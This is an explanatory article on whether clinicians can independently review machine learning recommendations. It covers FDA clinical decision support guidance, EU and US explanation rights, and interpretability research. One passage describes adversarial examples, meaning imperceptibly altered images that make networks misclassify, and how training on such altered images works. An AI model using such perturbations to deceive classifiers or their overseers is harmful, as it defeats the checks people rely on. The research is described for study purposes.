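# When Can the Person Who Receives a Machine Learning Recommendation Independently Review It?

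## What does it mean to review a recommendation independently?

A person can review a machine's recommendation independently if they can check for themselves whether it is right. The phrase comes from United States medical device law. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the maker intends the software to let health care professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

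That condition suits software that applies published rules. If a program matches a patient's lab results to a kidney disease guideline, a doctor can open the guideline and check the match. The condition is harder to apply to a program that derives its own rules from past cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), advises makers to base recommendations on information "whose meaning could be expected to be independently understood" by the professional. But many machine learning models predict from patterns that nobody has described. It is not obvious what a reviewer, the person who may accept or override the recommendation, could inspect in such a case.

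### How a model arrives at a recommendation

A machine learning model is a calculation whose settings come from past examples instead of a programmer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a very small model that estimated apartment prices in New York City. It started from a constant, added $350,000 for each bathroom, and added another amount for each square foot. The researchers fitted these weights to records of real sales. Anyone who knows the weights can work out the estimate on paper, and a buyer can name and count both inputs.

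Larger models are harder to review. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current image and language software, passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each. Training adjusts all the weights together until the final output matches the known outcomes as closely as possible. Some of the intermediate sums come to track patterns that help with prediction, called learned features. One might correspond to something a specialist would recognise, such as a cluster of calcium specks on a mammogram. Another might be a mixture of word choices, measurements and formatting that no specialist has had reason to name. If the two predict equally well, ordinary training doesn't favour the recognisable one. The output is usually a number, such as a probability, and the developer sets the threshold at which the software turns it into a recommendation.

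A recommendation's basis is whatever the developer offers as grounds for it. It may include a feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it moved the output. For an image, software usually draws these scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. Similar-case retrieval shows the reviewer past cases that the model treats as close to the current one, along with their outcomes. A rationale is a written explanation, and with a language model it may be the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that the model produces before its answer. Such explanations can be tested for faithfulness, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. A common test removes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and checks whether the output changes.

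### Following, predicting and judging

A reviewer who is given an explanation might do any of three things. She might follow it, in the sense that the words or colours make sense to her and she feels she knows how the model works. She might use it to predict the model's output for the next case. Or she might judge whether the recommendation is right. People use "understanding the AI" to mean any of the three. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that researchers do better to define understanding by what a person can do. In experiments that measure these abilities separately, some people have one without another.

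Baer and colleagues tested whether people who can predict an AI's answers also understand how it reaches them. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether a short stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size surrounded the relevant stretch, and a heat map highlighted it with varying accuracy. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more graphs. Of the 51 people with fully accurate heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. Part of that gap may reflect the difficulty of describing an abstract shape in words. Participants' own sense of understanding was even less reliable. In the group whose heat maps overlapped the right stretch by only 55%, 52.5% of predictions were correct,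 when chance would give 50%, yet 37% of the group agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Predicting a model well does not make people good at judging its outputs either. In the apartment study, which had four experiments and 3,800 participants, some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimates. The model used either two inputs or eight. As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its estimates. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad estimate than people who could not, whether the model used two inputs or eight.

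Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload kept participants who were busy with the weights from noticing the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage nearly disappeared when a line of text pointed out the layout. These results don't show that transparency is harmful in general, because the participants were lay people, the three-bathroom apartment was made up, and the two groups deviated about equally from the model's estimate for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. But being better able to predict the model never made participants better at catching its mistakes.

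Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared how well people predicted an AI's decisions with how well they made decisions using its advice. The simulated AI assessed whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. Its explanations were either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who predicted the AI's decision were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants who made the decision themselves still reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. The prediction task alone would have shown no difference between the explanations. Asking people which they liked would have favoured the worse one, since 65% of those who made the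 decisions said they trusted the ingredient lists more. Only 65 people saw explanations in the decision task, although the researchers report that a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

The law is concerned with the ability to judge whether a recommendation is right, because the professional has to decide about one patient. This is also the right test in other fields where a person makes the final decision. A basis is reviewable if it lets the reviewer judge a particular recommendation without simply trusting the model. A reviewer who knows the model's weights or can predict its next output may still be unable to do that.

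### Checking without starting over

The basis for a recommendation is worth having only if it makes checking the recommendation less work than doing the task from scratch. A doctor who ignores the software, works through the whole record and reaches her own conclusion has judged the case independently, but she could have done the same with no software, so the basis has contributed nothing.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the difference with a maze. A person asks an AI whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less work than searching for a route. This check is independent because it depends on the maze and the person's knowledge of what counts as a path, not on the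 AI's reliability or how it found the route.

The check has limits even in a maze. If a drawn path runs through a wall, the person reviewing it can tell that it is wrong, but another path may exist, and they still have to solve the maze to find out. Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, in which the question is which exit is nearest. A path to one exit is not enough to answer this, since either of the others might be closer. They conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. The drawing is equally clear and accurate in both versions, but whether it contains enough information to check the answer depends on the question.

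Most real tasks are much harder to verify than the maze. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so an explanation can be useful if it reduces the work of checking without eliminating it. A line covering 90% of the route would probably still help. They also point out that the reviewer must know enough about the task to recognise a good answer. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a patient will develop cancer, no one can confirm the answer at the time of the decision.

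### An invented case

In an invented example, a doctor uses software with a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from her health record and the radiologist's written report on her mammogram. The model puts her risk at 3.1%, against an average of 0.9%, and the software recommends an extra ultrasound scan. One of the FDA's examples of programs that may qualify for the exemption is similar. It uses family history, earlier mammogram results and the status of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, to suggest that a doctor consider a supplemental ultrasound. The invented model uses the radiologist's report because a program that analyses the image itself cannot qualify.

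No one knows that the model has learned the wording of one clinic's report template. The clinic sees many high-risk patients, so its stock phrases appeared unusually often in the training records of women who had cancer. The phrases are a good predictor for the clinic's patients as a group, and they would improve the model's score in an ordinary accuracy test. But this patient went to the clinic only because it was nearby, so in her case the phrases carry no information about cancer. Without them, her estimated risk would have been close to the average, and the software would not have recommended the scan.

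The ultrasound recommendation is wrong because the extra risk behind it comes from a fact about the clinic that does not apply to the patient. Her turning out to be healthy does not make it wrong. If her risk really were 3.1%, 969 of every 1,000 women like her would not have the cancer, and the scan might still be sensible for all of them. Fok and Weld make a similar point about two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If the outcome decides whether a lender was right to rely on the AI, the lender was right about one applicant and wrong about the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to grade reliance by what a person could expect at the time. The ultrasound recommendation fails by that standard, because someone who knew this about the clinic and the patient could have seen the error before any scan.

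Suppose the software displays a feature attribution in which the report text has the highest score. The doctor can easily understand that, and after some months he may also notice that patients from this clinic tend to get high estimates, which lets him predict the model's output rather well. But to judge the recommendation, he needs to know that the estimate depends on the template and that this patient had no medical reason for choosing the clinic. The patient could easily tell him why she went there, but the template's role is hidden in the model's weights. Even a complete and faithful account of the model would not be enough on its own because, as Baer and colleagues observe, a model can learn a spurious pattern, and an explanation can then describe the model correctly but be wrong about the task.

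### Over-reliance and the people involved

If the doctor accepts the recommendation and orders the unnecessary ultrasound, that is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a professional fails to act because no prompt appeared. Ordering the ultrasound would be an error of commission. An error of omission would occur if the same software gave no alert about a woman with a worrying family history and the doctor therefore did not follow up.

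Over-reliance does not always involve bias. A doctor who knows that the patient lives beside the clinic, sees that the estimate depends on the clinic's template and orders the scan anyway has trusted the software over good evidence. If he has seen only the figure of 3.1%, he makes the same mistake but has no contrary evidence to neglect. He then needs a different remedy, which is a better basis for judging the recommendation. A warning to be more sceptical would not help him tell this recommendation from the sound ones, and a doctor who overrides everything will also reject recommendations that are right.

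In this case, the doctor reviews the recommendation and the patient is subject to the decision. The exemption in US law covers software for health care professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certification to administer health care, but software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device. The doctor and the patient also have different needs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator who asks why a lender refused someone a loan may need a different kind of explanation from a manager who uses a model to make a business decision. The doctor has to decide whether the scan is warranted, while the patient may want to know why he is offering it, what it could find and whether she can refuse. She also knows why she chose the clinic, but the doctor has no reason to ask about that unless something on his screen draws his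 attention to where the report came from.

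## What does the law require the recipient to be shown?

For doctors in the United States, the requirements come from a short exemption and the FDA's guidance on it, which the agency has revised several times. European law and US credit law also entitle people affected by a decision to an explanation, though they may never see the recommendation behind it.

### The exemption and its four criteria

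Software that a maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the 21st Century Cures Act added in 2016, takes a software function out of that category if what the maker intends it to do meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
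2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when making a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

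The last criterion is about the maker's intention, so it does not depend on whether doctors actually review anything. Congress did not define "basis". The word "primarily" allows some reliance on the software. Because the decision concerns an individual patient, evidence that the software is accurate on average does not seem to be enough by itself.

Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, but it can still be sold. Its maker must follow the device rules, which may require FDA clearance or approval before sale. For some software the FDA exercises "enforcement discretion", which means that the product is legally a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. A program whose basis no doctor could review may therefore reach clinics, sometimes after the FDA has examined its safety and effectiveness and sometimes without that examination. The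 Secretary of Health and Human Services can also return software that meets all four criteria to device regulation, after notice and a comment period, on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The criterion on images and signals excludes every program that analyses a medical image, however well its output is explained, so a saliency map cannot help a maker qualify. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, along with ordinary pictures that software analyses for a medical purpose. Software that analyses heart-rhythm traces, genetic sequences or continuous glucose monitor readings is also excluded, because the FDA counts these as patterns. A single laboratory glucose result and a radiologist's written report are both acceptable medical information. The agency acknowledges a continuum between one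 measurement and a constant stream of them.

### How the FDA's reading has changed

The FDA published a draft interpretation in 2017 and replaced it with a second draft on 27 September 2019. According to *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* (Lenz, 2019), an algorithm's complexity mattered less in the new draft than whether the professional could independently confirm its output from the same inputs and basis, so machine learning could qualify. The draft also called for plain-language descriptions of the algorithm's "logic or rationale". The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2019) quoted that wording in its comments and predicted "lingering confusion" among developers and clinicians about which software the FDA would regulate.

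Two of the draft's machine learning examples differed in how much the maker explained. In the one quoted in Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software*, the maker had explained the logic and inputs and made them available to the professional, so the software could be exempt. The other, which appears in AGG's *A Very Fine Line*, was an algorithm "for which the logic and inputs are not explained". It tracked data such as blood test results and weight and alerted professionals to possible problems. It was a device, but the FDA did not plan to regulate it actively because it only informed the care of a non-serious condition. According to Lenz, the FDA would have continued to actively oversee software that professionals could not review if it was for serious or critical conditions.

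The final guidance of September 2022 was stricter. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) says many people thought the FDA had made the exemption narrower than Congress intended. The agency held that software offering a single specific diagnosis or treatment, or software for urgent decisions, did not count as "providing recommendations". To enable independent review, makers were to describe the inputs, the "algorithm logic or methods", the datasets and the validation in plain language. Some critics doubted that it was practical for makers of sophisticated AI tools to supply all this.

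On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued a revised version without seeking public comment first. It kept its view that software giving a single recommendation is a device, but said it would not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The law firm Covington points out that the agency did not explain how a developer should determine when only one option is appropriate.

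In the same revision, the FDA began treating urgency mainly as an obstacle to independent review. Previously, it had not counted urgent advice as a recommendation. An article in National Law Review pointed out that a line from the old position remained and suggested that this was an oversight. The FDA reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, according to the revision history in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the new version by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

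For models with learned features, the most important change is to the description of the algorithm. Makers should now summarise the "general approach" behind the recommendations, and the logic or methods are only an example of what the summary could include. National Law Review concludes that developers may have more ways to satisfy the independent-review criterion. This helps a maker who can describe how a model was trained and tested but cannot state the rule it uses. The description must still let the professional understand the basis of the recommendation, and the FDA does not explain how a summary of the training method could do that.

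### What the current guidance recommends

In the version of 29 January, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is meant for. They should also identify the medical information it needs and explain plainly how to obtain each input, why it is relevant and what quality it must have. They should describe how the algorithm was developed and validated, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for doctors to see whether the data represent their own patients and whether performance is untested or uneven in some groups. The output itself should give relevant information about the particular patient and flag what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

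Most of this material describes the product, so a maker can put it in labelling that is the same for every patient. If the labelling shows that few women under 40 took part in the validation study, a doctor has reason to be careful with every recommendation about a 35-year-old woman, but still can't tell from the labelling whether a particular recommendation is right. Only the patient-specific output changes from case to case, and the FDA is less definite about what it should contain. In the text that Innolitics transcribes, the agency says doctors will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Its examples are matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline and comparing the data with a reference database. It also advises makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and to avoid information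 overload.

The FDA's language is mostly about inputs and sources. The agency wants professionals to know what went into a recommendation, and it repeatedly contrasts "well-understood and accepted sources" with data that have no established relevance. In one example, a program predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against this program, but it would if the maker added genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. The guidance has no example of a model that combines familiar inputs into a learned feature that no doctor would recognise. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, in a list of approaches that a maker might summarise, and Covington notes that the FDA does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

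The FDA's one firm limit is that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the independent-review criterion. The agency reasons that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it displays every input and cites every study. The heart program would become a device, and lose the benefit of enforcement discretion, if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. That discretion can cover a program that sorts patients with chronic back pain into a care pathway, but not one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. The agency has given examples like these but has not defined how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical.

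Everything else in the list is advice. A maker may use a different approach as long as it enables the professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation. In principle, that could include methods the FDA does not discuss, such as showing the outcomes of similar past patients or having the software test its own explanations. The maker also decides, at least initially, whether the method works, since exempt software does not go through FDA review before sale.

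### The FDA's own examples

The agency's worked examples show the standard most clearly. In one, a program reads a patient's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options after her annual mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance, based on the cancers that later imaging and biopsy detected. The labelling identifies the program's purpose, users, patients and outputs. The decision is not urgent. The program does not process the mammogram image itself, so it meets the image criterion.

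The FDA nevertheless classes it as a device, for three reasons. The maker has not adequately disclosed the inputs, so the doctor can't tell what the program considers from the record or the radiologist's report. The maker also omits details of the datasets, including whether the development and validation data were independent and how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. Without these details, the doctor can't judge whether the results would hold for her patients. Finally, the program gives no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

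That phrase about key variables goes further than the agency's general recommendations, which do not use it. It nearly describes feature attribution, because a ranked list of influential inputs seems an obvious way to meet the objection. The FDA does not specify how a maker should identify the key variables, or how accurate or specific the list must be. A maker could correct all three faults and still leave the error in the invented mammography case undetected, since "radiologist's report" would be a truthful entry on the list. A breakdown of cancer cases by site might give a doctor a better clue, but only if she thought to connect it with where her patient had gone.

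The examples that pass have a different kind of basis, such as the practice guidelines one program applies to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The program names the guidelines, describes how the patient's information matches their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. A doctor can therefore check the match independently without knowing how the program works.

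Another program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The doctor has more to review here because ranking drugs from many studies involves judgement. The program gives her the basis of the ranking, explains how its makers selected the studies, identifies the full reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether treatments were randomly assigned. It also identifies the studies that most closely match the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The FDA lists a similar program, which ranks treatments for depression, among those that do not meet the requirement. That program discloses its inputs, and the decision is not urgent, but it is a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that most closely match the patient.

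The chemotherapy program therefore differs from the depression program in giving the doctor access to evidence that exists outside the software. Researchers ran the trials before anyone wrote the program, and a doctor can read them and disagree with the ranking. The mammography program has no such evidence for an individual recommendation. It relies on a pattern in 100,000 cases, and even a maker willing to disclose everything could only describe the cases and the model.

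A third example that passes is somewhat closer to machine learning. The software uses the age and daily step counts of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options such as an office visit or a chest scan. It shows the patient's averages over time beside those of people in its database with similar age, disease severity and demographics, and it warns about missing days or erratic readings. A doctor can then see whether her patient walks much less than comparable patients. She can review the suggestion because the software uses only two inputs and she already knows why a fall in walking might matter in lung disease. The FDA does not describe any of its three passing examples as a model trained on past cases to find its own features.

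### No test of whether doctors catch errors

All of these examples depend on what the maker discloses. The FDA does not recommend measuring whether doctors who receive the information notice a wrong recommendation. The closest it comes is to say, in one sentence of the text that Innolitics transcribes, that developers may in some cases need usability testing to evaluate whether they have met the independent-review criterion. The agency does not say which cases, what the participants should do, or what result would count as a pass.

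A usability test might show that doctors can find the list of inputs and explain what it means. That would be weak evidence that they can review the basis for a recommendation, because seeing the model's weights did not help people in the apartment experiments catch its mistakes. A maker could instead give doctors a mix of right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each they override. The guidance permits this test, and a good result would be direct evidence that doctors can review the basis. But a maker can follow all of the FDA's recommendations without running it, and a bad result would not violate any stated requirement.

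### Explanations for the people affected

European data protection law gives a right of explanation to the person a decision is about. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right is aimed at decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

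The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every computational step would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

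This standard is stricter than the FDA's in one respect, because the explanation has to cover what the system did with one person's data. It also has a different purpose, which is to let the customer find out whether the company used a wrong address or an old debt, and contest the refusal. An explanation of how the result would change if her data were different helps her do that. It does not show whether people with her data tend to miss payments, which someone would need to know to judge whether the assessment was right.

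The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions usually don't apply when a human makes the decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The US exemption also depends on reliance, but the FDA looks at how heavily the maker intends the professional to rely on the software, while the European court looked at the role the score played in practice.

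The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties towards users and people affected. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer should be able to catch. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the system is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and emergency patient triage. Most medical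 software is high-risk under a different provision, as part of a regulated product, so Article 86 does not apply to it.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone Articles 13 and 14. These articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, with a start date of 2 August 2026. But it depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, which is in the postponed chapter, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

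US lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. In effect, the explanation must be faithful to the decision. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and must disclose the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the commentary's example, "age of automobile". An applicant who receives that reason learns a factor that counted against her and can check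 how old her car is, but she has no means of judging whether a car's age is a good ground for refusing her a loan.

### Generative AI and who answers for errors

The January 2026 guidance left open how the exemption applies to generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests. The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not settle this either. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and invited comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, on subjects including risk assessment and software agents.

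The FDA's discussion paper centres on a grid that rates risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not help a developer determine whether a product is a device. A chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions might be exempt or might need clearance, and the discussion paper does not help its maker determine which.

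For products that are devices, the FDA is considering how much testing to require before sale and how much monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that generative software may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample to be practical. Covington reports that the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards. If it did, regulators would know less about a device's errors when doctors started using it, so doctors' ability to spot a wrong output would matter more.

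The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice conflicted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems, asks the agency to apply the statutory exemptions before it rates any risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it also asks that the rating reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care, so the same software would be rated less risky if a doctor reviewed its output first.

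*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The Chamber's request concerns risk ratings, not liability, but the two positions are in tension. If a maker gets a lower risk rating because a doctor will check the output, the doctor has taken on part of the job of keeping patients safe, which makes it harder to argue that only the maker should answer for a mistake.

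The providers' argument is strongest for errors that are visible only across many patients. A maker can test a system on thousands of cases and find that it does badly with one clinic's reports, which a doctor seeing a few of those patients would probably never discover. The argument is weaker for errors that depend on something the patient told the doctor that no one entered in the record. Only the doctor could catch such an error, and it would be reasonable to hold her responsible for missing it only if the software had shown her enough to see that what the patient told her mattered.

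## What could the basis be when a model relies on features nobody can name?

Some models predict accurately from patterns that specialists have looked for and failed to identify. The maker of such a model cannot give the pattern as a reason because nobody can describe it. The maker can offer four other things as a basis: the inputs, the computation, evidence about the case that a person can check, and the model's track record. Of these, only the checkable evidence lets a reviewer judge directly whether a particular recommendation is right, and for some learned features there may be no such evidence.

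### Recognising race in X-rays

The best-known medical example is predicting a patient's race from an X-ray. Radiologists generally believe that they can't do this, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to do it. They used three collections of chest X-rays, totaling about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients, and treated patients' self-reported race as the correct answer. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient from a racial group higher than a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

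Across Asian, Black and white patients, the networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on new images from the collection they had trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two collections. A network trained on mammograms scored 0.81.

The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density had little effect. When the researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares, a single square was usually almost as informative as the whole image. Covering the areas that a saliency map highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. The networks also did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The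 team could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

Some evidence suggests that part of the signal may be a mixture of things that doctors can name. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the team trained a network on data with equal rates of disease across groups. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues discuss, reached only 0.66. In heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across hospitals but did much worse on race. They seemed to predict race from characteristics already known to differ between the groups.

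A network trained to detect race also shows only that the image contains this information, which a network trained to detect disease might ignore. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95 for a network trained to recognise race from mammograms. Networks trained to measure breast density and then adapted to recognise race reached only 0.79 to 0.83. Other studies have found that diagnostic models perform differently across racial groups, so Gichoya and colleagues suspect that these models do use racial information, but their own experiments did not test this.

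Hidden patterns can also be medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that use photographs of the retina to predict smoking status and blood pressure, and others that use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation that relied on an unfamiliar pattern would lose predictions like these.

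### Patterns too faint to see

The X-ray experiments do not rule out that radiologists could learn to see the pattern. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied patterns in ordinary photographs that are too faint for people to notice. They began with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network gives the wrong answer. They argued that the alterations change real patterns that help predict what is in a photograph, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a quirk of the networks.

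"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its value tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the most damaging small change allowed to every image. A useful, non-robust feature predicts well in normal photographs, but a tiny alteration can reverse its prediction. Standard training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

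To test whether a network could learn to classify photographs from the faint patterns alone, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled to a person. They might alter a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They did this for a collection of small photographs in ten classes, choosing each new label at random, and trained a new network on the result. The new network correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

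A small amount of visible information may have leaked into that training set, so a second version is more convincing. In it, all the images in a class received the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained on this version was still right 43.7% of the time, which it could not have achieved without the faint patterns.

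In a later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute how meaningful these patterns are. They tested the patterns with training methods that do not use labels, and compared each method's accuracy on the non-robust features with its accuracy on full images. On one set of photographs, the non-robust features gave 65% of the full-image accuracy when the network trained on labels, but only 7% and 14% with two of the label-free methods. They conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This makes the features less likely to reflect anything deep about cats and dogs, but many medical models do train on labelled examples and could learn similar shortcuts.

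People may also be able to recognise some of these features, even if nobody can name them now. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with patterns that make sense to people, although others are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed how computers would label adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

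Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only an animal's ears and tail leaves out part of what produced the answer, while a complete one includes patterns that mean nothing to the reader.

### Four candidates for a basis

Suppose a model flags a chest X-ray as showing a high risk of lung cancer, and it relies partly on a texture that no radiologist can see. The maker could first tell the radiologist what the inputs were. She could then check whether the software had used the right patient's scan, whether the image was sharp enough, and whether the inputs included the patient's smoking history. She would catch some mistakes this way but learn nothing about the texture. The FDA's advice to use inputs with a well-understood meaning does not solve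 this, because familiar inputs can contain unfamiliar patterns. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone.

The maker could also disclose the computation. With all the weights, an engineer could repeat the calculation and confirm that the software had worked as designed. A good summary might tell the radiologist that one internal feature, which responded mainly to the upper left lung, had an unusually high value. But when she looks there, she sees normal tissue. She doesn't know what a high value of that feature should mean medically, so she can't say whether the model was right to raise the risk. Models simple enough to read avoid this problem by using only features that people can name.

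Evidence about the case is more useful. The software might point to a small nodule, or to an earlier scan in which the nodule was smaller. The radiologist can then judge for herself whether this evidence justifies a follow-up, even if the model didn't use the nodule to reach its answer. She can't do this when there is no nodule. The model may be wrong, or the texture may be an early sign of cancer that people can't see, and detecting such signs would be the best reason to use the software. She would lose that benefit if she overrode every flag she couldn't confirm by eye, but accepting them all would mean trusting the model without independent review.

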